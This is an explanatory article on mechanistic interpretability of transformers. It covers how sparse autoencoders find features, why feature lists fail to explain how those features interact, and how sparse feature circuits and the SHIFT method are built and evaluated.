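# From features to circuits: explaining how interpretable features interact in transformers

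## What are features and circuits in a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and the last step produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Training sets the weights, the numbers the layers use to multiply and add, so engineers don't choose them one by one. A developer can therefore have access to every weight in a model and still not know how it gets from a question to an answer.

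Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a model's weights and activations (the numbers that the network computes on a particular input) and try to describe the computation in terms a person can follow. Their two main concepts are features and circuits. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that is active on inputs sharing some property, such as text in Arabic script. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that account for some behaviour of the model.

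### The parts of a transformer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) gave the description of transformer layers that later work on circuits builds on. It centres on the residual stream, a vector at each token position that starts as the token's embedding and to which each layer adds its output. A layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it as input, and "writes" to the stream by adding a linear projection of its result. Because the stream is a sum, what layer 3 writes is still there for layer 20 to read, unless a layer in between cancels it. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another gives the fixed "virtual weights" between them.

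Each block of a transformer has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get the activations of its neurons, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to write back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The nonlinear step makes these layers hard to analyse, because the effect of two inputs together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and said they had much less success with them.

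Attention heads move information from one position to another. The heads of a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. For position $i$ that output is

$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(x^{T}W_Q^{T}W_K\,x\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the stream vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the attention pattern $A$. They form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there.

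An error in one-layer models shows how the QK and OV circuits work separately. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK circuit links "keep" to the current token ("in" or "at") and the OV circuit links "keep" to the next token ("mind" or "bay"), so no part of the head depends on all three words.

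The split also permits a shortcut that much later work relies on, which is to run the model once, record all attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model without MLP layers, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so the tokens' contributions add up. But the second run doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

### Why single neurons make poor units

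The search for features and circuits began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and made three claims, which it labelled speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence for the second claim included a neuron that detects cars. Its weights connect it to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and to wheel detectors in the lower part, so a person who knows what the earlier neurons detect can read a rule for recognising cars from the weights.

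One layer later, InceptionV1 has no pure car neuron. The car feature is spread over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and noted that they make circuits harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

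The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it has exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them using $x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b)$, where each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were usually active. When features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

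A small example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose that five features have directions of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with value 1, the overlap of the stored vector with each direction is 1 for the first feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and negative for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes the false readings and leaves the first feature at 0.69. If the first and third features are both active with value 1, each has an overlap of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias and ReLU reduce to zero. The inactive second feature, which lies between them, has an overlap of 0.62 and ends up at 0.31, so the network recovers the wrong feature. Researchers call this unwanted overlap interference, and it is tolerable only if features are seldom active together.

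It is unclear how far results from toy models apply to large models, and superposition may not fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models with activations so sparse that superposition was impossible, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are directions that overlap, someone has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. For an activation vector $x$, with $d_i$ as the direction of feature $i$, it has four ingredients:

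- Encoder: $f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$
- Decoder: $\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$
- Reconstruction loss: $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$
- Sparsity penalty: $\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$

The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the feature directions, each weighted by its feature's activation. Training lowers the sum of the two losses over many activations. Using more features can make the reconstruction of $x$ more accurate but tends to increase the penalty, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ because otherwise the SAE could lower it by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$, without changing the reconstruction. The L0 of the dictionary on a token is the number of features with nonzero activation on that token, and papers usually give the average. A low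 L0 means a short description of each activation, but generally also a less exact one.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs of this form on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. An SAE's error is the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, $x-\hat{x}$. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 1 to 15% of the variance for its SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small open model. The error matters for circuits because the model's later layers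 use all of $x$, including the part that the features don't capture.

SAEs can find features that no single neuron matches. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and looked closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded mainly to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Even the neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so studying the model one neuron at a time would not have revealed the feature.

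### Ablation and attribution

A feature that tracks Arabic text might still have no effect on the model's output. The SAE is trained only on activations, not on their effects, so researchers can use those effects as a separate check. The most direct check is ablation, which means removing a unit and seeing what changes. Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to its MLP layer, set the Arabic feature to zero, and then ran the rest of the model. In one short Arabic passage, predictions of the tokens in Arabic script got worse, while the prediction of the full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts, got better. Some researchers set the unit to its average value instead of zero, which keeps its typical contribution and removes only what is specific to the input.

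Ablating every unit in turn requires a separate run for each, which is impractical with millions of features. Attribution takes less computation and estimates how much one unit contributed to another unit, or to the output, on a given input. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with the phrases "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the model's preference for "are" over "is" as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They record a unit's activation on both phrases and compute the gradient on "The teacher", which is the rate at which the preference changes as the activation increases. The attribution is this gradient times the change in activation from the singular phrase to the plural. If the activation is 0.5 for the singular and 2.5 for the plural, and the gradient is 0.3, the attribution is 0.6. Giving the unit its plural value while the model processes "The teacher" should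 therefore shift the preference towards "are" by about 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the attributions of all units.

This is a straight-line estimate of a curved function, so it can be inaccurate. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most units but too low in the earliest layers. When the connection between two units is linear, the first unit's contribution, measured from zero, is exactly its activation times the weight between them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build their account of circuits on such products. To get linear connections, they replace the MLP layers with sparse networks called transcoders.

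### Features first, then their interactions

Ameisen and colleagues divide the work into two steps, first identifying the features and then describing the circuits through which they interact to produce the output. Features come first because, as with the 25 connections, no one can say what a connection does while the units at its ends each mean several things. Bricken and colleagues called the first step "just the beginning", and in 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, wrote that representations alone cannot explain how a model does things.

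For a given behaviour, completing the second step would mean knowing which features cause which others, by what route (through which attention heads and MLP layers, and from which token position to which), and on which inputs. A graph of the features active on one prompt, which the review calls an execution trace, covers only that input. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without directly showing how the model adds numbers in general.

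The account must also predict the effects of interventions. Olah and colleagues held in 2020 that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, likewise defines circuits as causal subgraphs and treats ablation and related interventions as tests of hypotheses about them.

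An explanation must also be short. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues rewrote all the weights of one-layer models without MLPs as tables relating tokens to tokens, so that every number had a known meaning. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV table of a single head has some 2.5 billion entries. They compared the resulting understanding to that of a person who looks at a large database and knows what it means to query it. Such a person fully understands the algorithm but can't hold all the contents in their head.

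## Why does a list of features not explain how they interact?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on the activations of a single layer. Its loss doesn't involve the weights that produced those activations or the weights that act on them next. Suppose two models had identical activations at layer 10 but different weights in layer 11. An SAE trained on layer 10 would find the same features in both, with the same labels, even though those features would have different effects later in each model. A list of features describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how earlier features produced it or what later layers do with it.

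### What a feature's label leaves out

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. For large dictionaries, a language model does this work. The label describes when the feature is active, which can differ from what the model uses it for. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model output words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs, so someone who read only the activating passages might dismiss it as meaningless.

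A feature's label can take into account how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested labels by steering, or artificially strengthening a feature and observing how the output changes. Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature failed to capture these changes. Labels based on the tokens the feature makes more likely did better, and labels that combined both did best.

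Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, that activations alone do not in general determine a feature's effect, however much data a researcher collects. Natural prompts move a model's activations in some directions and never in others. Two models could give the same outputs on every activation that those prompts produce, and still respond differently to a change in one of the other directions. Steering or ablating a feature can cause such a change, so no correlation between activations and outputs can determine its effect. The gradient can determine the effect, at least for small changes, because it is computed from the model's own weights.

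In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked as most important barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91 to 97% of cases. A regression on the feature's activation was correct in only 17 to 35%, which is worse than chance, perhaps partly because it used only the last token position and so predicted no change for features that are never active there.

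Even a measured effect may hold for only one prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features of Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to arbitrary words and the model has to label a new list of words. Removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features of similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Yet features selected in this way had mostly diffuse effects on the logits, as one would expect if they help the model look up a label, since the correct label changes from prompt to prompt.

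### Why separate effects do not add up

A feature's direction is fixed, but the next MLP layer can already make its effect depend on context. Each neuron in that layer takes a weighted sum of the residual stream. If the stream is a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation $f_i$, then the output of neuron $k$ is

$$n_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_i f_i\,(w_k\cdot d_i)\Big)$$

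where $w_k$ is the neuron's vector of input weights and $b_k$ its bias. (The formula leaves out the SAE's error and the rescaling that most transformers apply before the layer.) The terms inside the brackets simply add up. The ReLU outside them is the difficulty, because whether it passes a feature's contribution on or blocks it depends on the other terms in the sum.

Take a neuron with two features, $a$ and $b$, and the input $0.6a+0.6b-1$:

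| $a$ | $b$ | Input | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If $a$ stands for the word "bank" and $b$ for text about rivers, this neuron responds to mentions of river banks. Neither $a$ nor $b$ affects the output on its own, so their separate effects sum to zero, but the output is 0.2 when both are present.

Measuring effects by removing features doesn't help either. With both features active, removing either $a$ or $b$ alone lowers the output by 0.2, so the two effects add up to 0.4, twice the actual output. The gradient with respect to $a$ is 0.6 when $b$ is active and 0 when it isn't, so an attribution computed on one prompt can be wrong for another.

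In a real model, this happens in many neurons at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons. Tracing how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it can therefore mean following an infeasible number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They write the attribution from an earlier feature with activation $z$ to a later one with activation $z'$ as

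$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z}=z\left(\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\right)$$

where $y$ stands for the activations of the MLP layer between them. The activation $z$ naturally changes with the input, but so does $\partial y/\partial z$, for the reason the small neuron shows.

Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an early feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt might show that this feature is important for activating a certain later feature. But it wouldn't show whether English surnames can also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature is active on some prompts where the later feature isn't. Averaging the attribution over many prompts gives a more general number, but it no longer shows how much the connection matters on any one prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by replacing the MLP layer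 with a transcoder.

Another response would be to measure the interactions as well as the separate effects, but there are a great many possible interactions. A set of $n$ active features contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples, and there are $2^n$ ways of keeping some features and removing the rest. With 16 features, there are 120 pairs, 560 triples and 65,536 combinations. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs had at most about 300 features active on an average token, and 300 features form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Most of these groups may not interact, but the list of features doesn't show which ones do.

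### Measuring the gap with compact proofs

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to quantify how much a dictionary leaves unexplained. It starts from the idea of a compact proof. Running a model on every item in a dataset and recording the results proves exactly how well it performs, but this takes the maximum amount of computation and requires no understanding of the model. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove a good bound on its performance with less computation. A shorter proof and a tighter bound therefore indicate a better explanation. Researchers had previously written such proofs by hand for toy models, including a transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face).

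The 2026 paper sets out how, in principle, to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary with one set of features that rebuilds the activations of several layers at once. Let $u$ be the list of feature activations on some input, $\hat a_l$ the activations of layer $l$ as the crosscoder rebuilds them from $u$, and $f_l$ the function that layer $l$ computes. If the rebuilt activations of layer $l-1$ are within a distance $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ of the true ones, then those of layer $l$ are within

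$$\varepsilon_l=K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\lVert f_l(\hat a_{l-1})-\hat a_l\rVert$$

The first term is inherited error. $K_l$, the layer's Lipschitz constant, limits how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The second term is new error, found by feeding the rebuilt activations of layer $l-1$ through the real layer and comparing the result with the crosscoder's reconstruction of layer $l$. Repeating this step through all the layers gives a bound on the error at the output. Adding the distance between the rebuilt output and the correct answer, which is easy to compute, gives a bound on the model's loss.

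Errors can grow quickly across layers. If $K_l$ were 3 in each of four layers, an initial error of 0.1 would become 8.1 even if no layer added new error.

Computing the new error exactly would mean running the layer on all active features together, and the point of the proof is to avoid that work. The paper therefore approximates the layer by a sum of functions $g_v$, each of which depends on the activation of a single feature $v$:

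$$\lVert f_l(\hat a_{l-1})-\hat a_l\rVert\;\le\;\Big\lVert f_l(\hat a_{l-1})-\sum_v g_v(u_v)\Big\rVert+\Big\lVert\sum_v g_v(u_v)-\hat a_l\Big\rVert$$

One could compute each $g_v$ in advance and look it up for every input. The first term on the right is the error from treating features one at a time, so it measures their interaction.

For MLP layers, the paper makes a simple choice of $g_v$. At each neuron, and separately for each input, it keeps only the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input, called the dominant feature, and ignores the rest. In the river bank example, with both features active, keeping only $a$ gives a predicted output of 0 instead of 0.2. The paper doesn't compute this error exactly. It uses a cruder upper limit, the size of the input it has ignored, which here is 0.6. Multiplied by the strength of the neuron's output weights, this gives the interaction metric.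 For neuron $k$, dominant feature $i$ and another active feature $j$ it is

$$I_k(i,j)=\frac{\lVert (W_{\text{out}})_k\rVert}{N}\,\big\lvert u_j\,(w_k\cdot d_j)\big\rvert$$

where $(W_{\text{out}})_k$ holds the output weights of neuron $k$, and $N$ is the typical size of the residual stream at that layer, which makes layers comparable.

The metric takes little compute, but it also counts contributions that simply add up. If the example neuron's bias were +1 instead of −1, the ReLU would never block anything and each feature would add exactly 0.6 to the output, whatever the other did, yet the metric would be the same. It is best read as measuring how much features share neurons, which is necessary for interaction in an MLP layer but doesn't guarantee it. As a check, the researchers computed Shapley–Taylor indices, a standard measure that compares the output with and without each feature and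 each pair, but takes far more compute. Ablations based on the two measures gave similar results.

### What the crosscoder experiment found

The main experiment used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple English stories. The researchers trained a crosscoder with 1,536 features to reconstruct the activations at 17 points, before and after the attention and MLP layers of the model's four blocks. On average, a neuron's dominant feature supplied only about 30% of the total input the neuron received from features, counting positive and negative contributions alike. Describing each neuron by a single feature therefore leaves out most of that input.

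The team then trained new crosscoders with the ignored input added to the loss as a penalty. The dominant feature's share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase. In an automated test with GPT-4o, the features were about as easy to describe as before.

To test whether the dominant features had taken over the computation, the researchers removed all other features at every neuron of an MLP layer and measured the loss recovered. This is 100% if the model predicts text as well as the original and 0% if it does no better than with the MLP layer deleted. In the second layer, the dominant features alone kept 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty.

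The 63% is a share of what the crosscoder itself recovers. Using all features, the crosscoders recovered over 90% of the loss in the first layer but only 13% in the last. Strengthening the penalty also worsens reconstruction. At five times the strength used for the 63% figure, the full reconstruction in the second layer was only half as good as that of the crosscoder without a penalty.

The metric picks up relationships that a comparison of feature directions would miss. Two features with nearly the same direction are usually near-duplicates, such as two for the comma after a story's opening phrase. Strongly interacting pairs also include features with different meanings, such as one for adjectives and one for the opening phrases of a story. Grouping features by their interactions produced 73 clusters. GPT-4o was shown some members of a cluster and asked which of five other features also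 belonged to it. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests that the features within a cluster share some theme, though it doesn't show that the model uses each cluster as a unit.

The assumption of one dominant feature per neuron doesn't suit every computation. The researchers also applied the penalty to a one-layer transformer that performs modular addition, where earlier work had found that each neuron combines at least a sine and a cosine, both of which the model needs. Once the dominant feature's share passed 60%, the reconstruction broke down. The paper sketches a version of the metric that allows several dominant features per neuron but doesn't explore it fully.

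The proof is still only a plan. The bound for the whole model is vacuous, meaning too loose to guarantee anything about performance, although the bound for a single MLP layer is not. The paper does not fully treat attention or layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each layer. The experiments cover only models of up to about a billion parameters, and small models like TinyStories may have unusually interpretable neurons.

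### How nearly the effects add up at the output

Individual neurons can combine features non-additively even when the features' effects on the model's output nearly add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The six behaviours they studied included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token position and removed subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation untouched, including the SAE's error. They measured the output, usually a difference between two logits, for 384 subsets. They fitted an additive model, which sums a fixed effect for each feature, to 256 of these subsets and tested its predictions on the other 128.

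Their measure, the additivity residual, is the share of the output's variation that the best sum of separate effects fails to explain. It is one third for the river bank neuron. Neither feature does anything alone, but the best-fitting sum assigns part of the joint effect of 0.2 to each, which accounts for the other two thirds of the variation. At the main layer of each language model, the typical residual was much smaller, between 1.5% and 8.2% depending on the model and the behaviour. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs improved the ranking of the test subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

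This result limits how far the argument from single neurons applies. A plausible explanation is that removing a few features leaves most neurons on the same side of their thresholds, where they behave linearly. Consistent with this, the residual fell in eight of nine cases when the researchers removed only half of each feature's contribution. The residual was usually larger at earlier layers, where a change still has to pass through more of the model. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, it was 27% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24.

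How closely the effects of features add up also depends on which features are chosen. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 features with random mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same sum. In all 18 combinations, the effects of the original features came closer to adding up than those of the mixtures. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 2.2% for the SAE features and 12% for the mixtures. This is evidence that SAE features are better units for describing a computation than arbitrary directions, even though the SAE was trained without regard to the computation.

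But the researchers fitted the effects separately for each prompt, so a small residual is compatible with the finding by Hoang and colleagues that the same feature has different effects in different contexts. A small residual also does not identify the later features through which an effect reaches the output, which a circuit is supposed to describe.

Additivity failed much more clearly when the team added features instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each with a fixed strength and at a different layer, and measured how 1,024 combinations changed the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Summing the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Including pairwise terms reduced this to 39%, but made predictions worse for law questions.

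Adding up the effects of removing each feature separately can wrongly predict whether removing them together will raise or lower the score, and better reconstruction doesn't seem to fix this. In a comparison of six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, an SAE's reconstruction error on a prompt was almost unrelated to how often these errors occurred, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 for the three behaviours tested.

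## How can circuits be built from sparse autoencoder features?

An SAE at a single layer can show that a feature affects the output, but not which later features carry that effect. To find those later features, Marks and colleagues placed SAEs throughout a model and estimated how strongly the features of one SAE influence those of another. The result is a sparse feature circuit, a graph whose nodes are mostly SAE features and whose edges are estimated effects. The first version of their paper, in 2024, covered only Pythia-70M, and the version published in 2025 added Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 26 layers.

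### From activations to a graph

For Pythia-70M, the team trained SAEs on the embeddings and on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. For Gemma-2-2B, they used a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope, with 16,384 features at each point. At every such point they rewrite the activation $x$ as

$$x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+\varepsilon(x)$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the SAE's error, so the right-hand side equals $x$ exactly and the model's output stays the same. Each feature at each token position becomes a node, and each error becomes a node of its own.

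In this rewriting, the error is computed as $x$ minus the reconstruction, so any change a feature makes to the reconstruction is offset by an opposite change in the error. Their sum stays the same, and every feature would have a gradient of zero. The researchers therefore treat the error as a constant when they compute the features' gradients.

The next step is to find the nodes that matter for a behaviour. This takes a number $m$ that measures the behaviour, such as the preference for "are" over "is", and two prompts: a clean one ("The teacher") and a patch one ("The teachers"). The indirect effect of a node $a$ is

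$$\mathrm{IE}(a)=m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=a_{\text{patch}})\big)-m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" means that the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, sets $a$ to its value from the patch prompt, and lets the rest of the model recompute. Rather than run the model once per node, Marks and colleagues estimate this effect. The simplest estimate, called attribution patching, is the attribution described in the first section:

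$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(a)=\nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

The estimate can be badly wrong where the model is nonlinear. Suppose a feature's activation $a$ is 0.5 on the clean prompt and 2.5 on the patch prompt, and that $m=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, so the feature has no effect until its activation passes 1. The true effect is 1.5. But the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the feature would be left out of the circuit. If the two prompts are swapped, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is −2, while the true effect is −1.5.

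Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\alpha$ takes the values $0, \tfrac1N, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}$, with $N=10$. In the example, the ten points are 2.5, 2.3, and so on down to 0.7. The gradient is 1 at eight of them and 0 at the other two, so the estimate is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. This method takes more computation because it can't treat a node and the nodes that depend on it in the same pass, and the amount grows with both $N$ and the depth of the model. The team used integrated gradients for its experiments because they were much more accurate in the early layers of Pythia-70M, where attribution patching gives estimates that are too low.

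Even an exact indirect effect measures the result of changing only one node at a time, so it can miss features that have an effect only in combination, like those of the river bank neuron in the previous section.

Marks and colleagues average each node's estimated effect over a dataset and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold $T_N$ in absolute value. If all prompts follow a template, so that the subject is always at the same position, they treat the same feature at different positions as separate nodes. For ordinary text, they first sum the effects over positions, so each feature appears only once. When there is no natural second prompt, they estimate the effect of setting the node to zero.

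Last come the edges. For an earlier node $u$ and a later node $v$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u\to v)=\nabla_v m\;\cdot\;\nabla_{u}^{\text{direct}}\,v\;\cdot\;(u_{\text{patch}}-u_{\text{clean}})$$

The middle factor is the rate at which $v$ changes with $u$ while all nodes between them stay constant, so an effect that travels through a third node doesn't count towards the edge between $u$ and $v$. If $u$ rises by 2, $v$ rises by 0.4 for each unit of $u$, and $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of $v$, the edge has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The researchers keep edges above a second threshold, $T_E$. They compute both gradients on the clean prompt, so the edges don't get the correction that integrated gradients give the nodes.

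### How well the circuits account for verb agreement

The main tests concern subject–verb agreement. The prompts range from "The parents", which needs a plural verb, to "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb even though a plural noun is closer. To score a circuit $C$, the researchers set every node outside it to its average value and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

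$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every node has its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1. For completeness, they remove the circuit and compute the faithfulness of what is left, which should ideally be 0.

In the feature circuits, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits built the same way from neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 neurons, respectively, to account for half of the behaviour. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits destroyed the models' performance on the task, while causing the same damage with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

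The comparison somewhat favors the features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers reduced faithfulness moderately. When the researchers removed those of the residual stream, the model could no longer perform the task well, however many features the circuit contained. The scores also exclude the first third of each model, because early nodes mostly respond to particular words and the test prompts contained different words from the prompts used to find the circuits.

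People also found the features easier to understand than neurons. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 100, features from an agreement circuit in Pythia-70M averaged 62, random features 53 and neurons from the corresponding neuron circuit 30. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might rate the features differently. The raters also tended to label features by topic and overlook grammar, a drawback in a study of verb agreement.

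Such a graph can explain how a model makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Given "The girls that the teacher sees", the model should prefer "have" to "has". In Pythia-70M, early features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural, and some of them feed directly into features that promote matching verb forms. In a second pathway, other features detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and attention moves the subject's number to the clause's last word. Gemma-2-2B also has features that carry the number to the verb by staying active throughout a plural noun phrase, except on singular phrases inside it such as "the teacher". In both models, the circuit shares over 85% of its features with the one for agreement across prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars"), which suggests that the models handle the two constructions in much the same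 way.

The researchers chose thresholds that kept the circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B. Each circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, so the nodes described in the previous paragraph reproduce about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb.

### Removing a bias with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues also used circuits to change what a classifier relies on. For each language model, they trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

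Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has a person look at every feature in the classifier's circuit and remove those that seem irrelevant to the task. In Pythia-70M, the circuit had 67 features, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, such as one that responds to words about women and promotes "husband". In Gemma-2-2B, they removed 43 of 46. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data. The table gives accuracies in per cent. For gender, 50% is ideal because the classifier's answers then no longer reveal it. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

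| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
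| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, although the researchers chose the features without such data. (For Gemma-2-2B, they did use balanced data to pick the layer where the original classifier did worst.) Neurons did not work as a replacement for features. Almost none had a recognisable meaning, so a person couldn't judge which to remove. Even when the researchers used the balanced data to select the neurons most responsible for the bias, removing them raised profession accuracy only to 75.5% in Pythia-70M and lowered it slightly in Gemma-2-2B.

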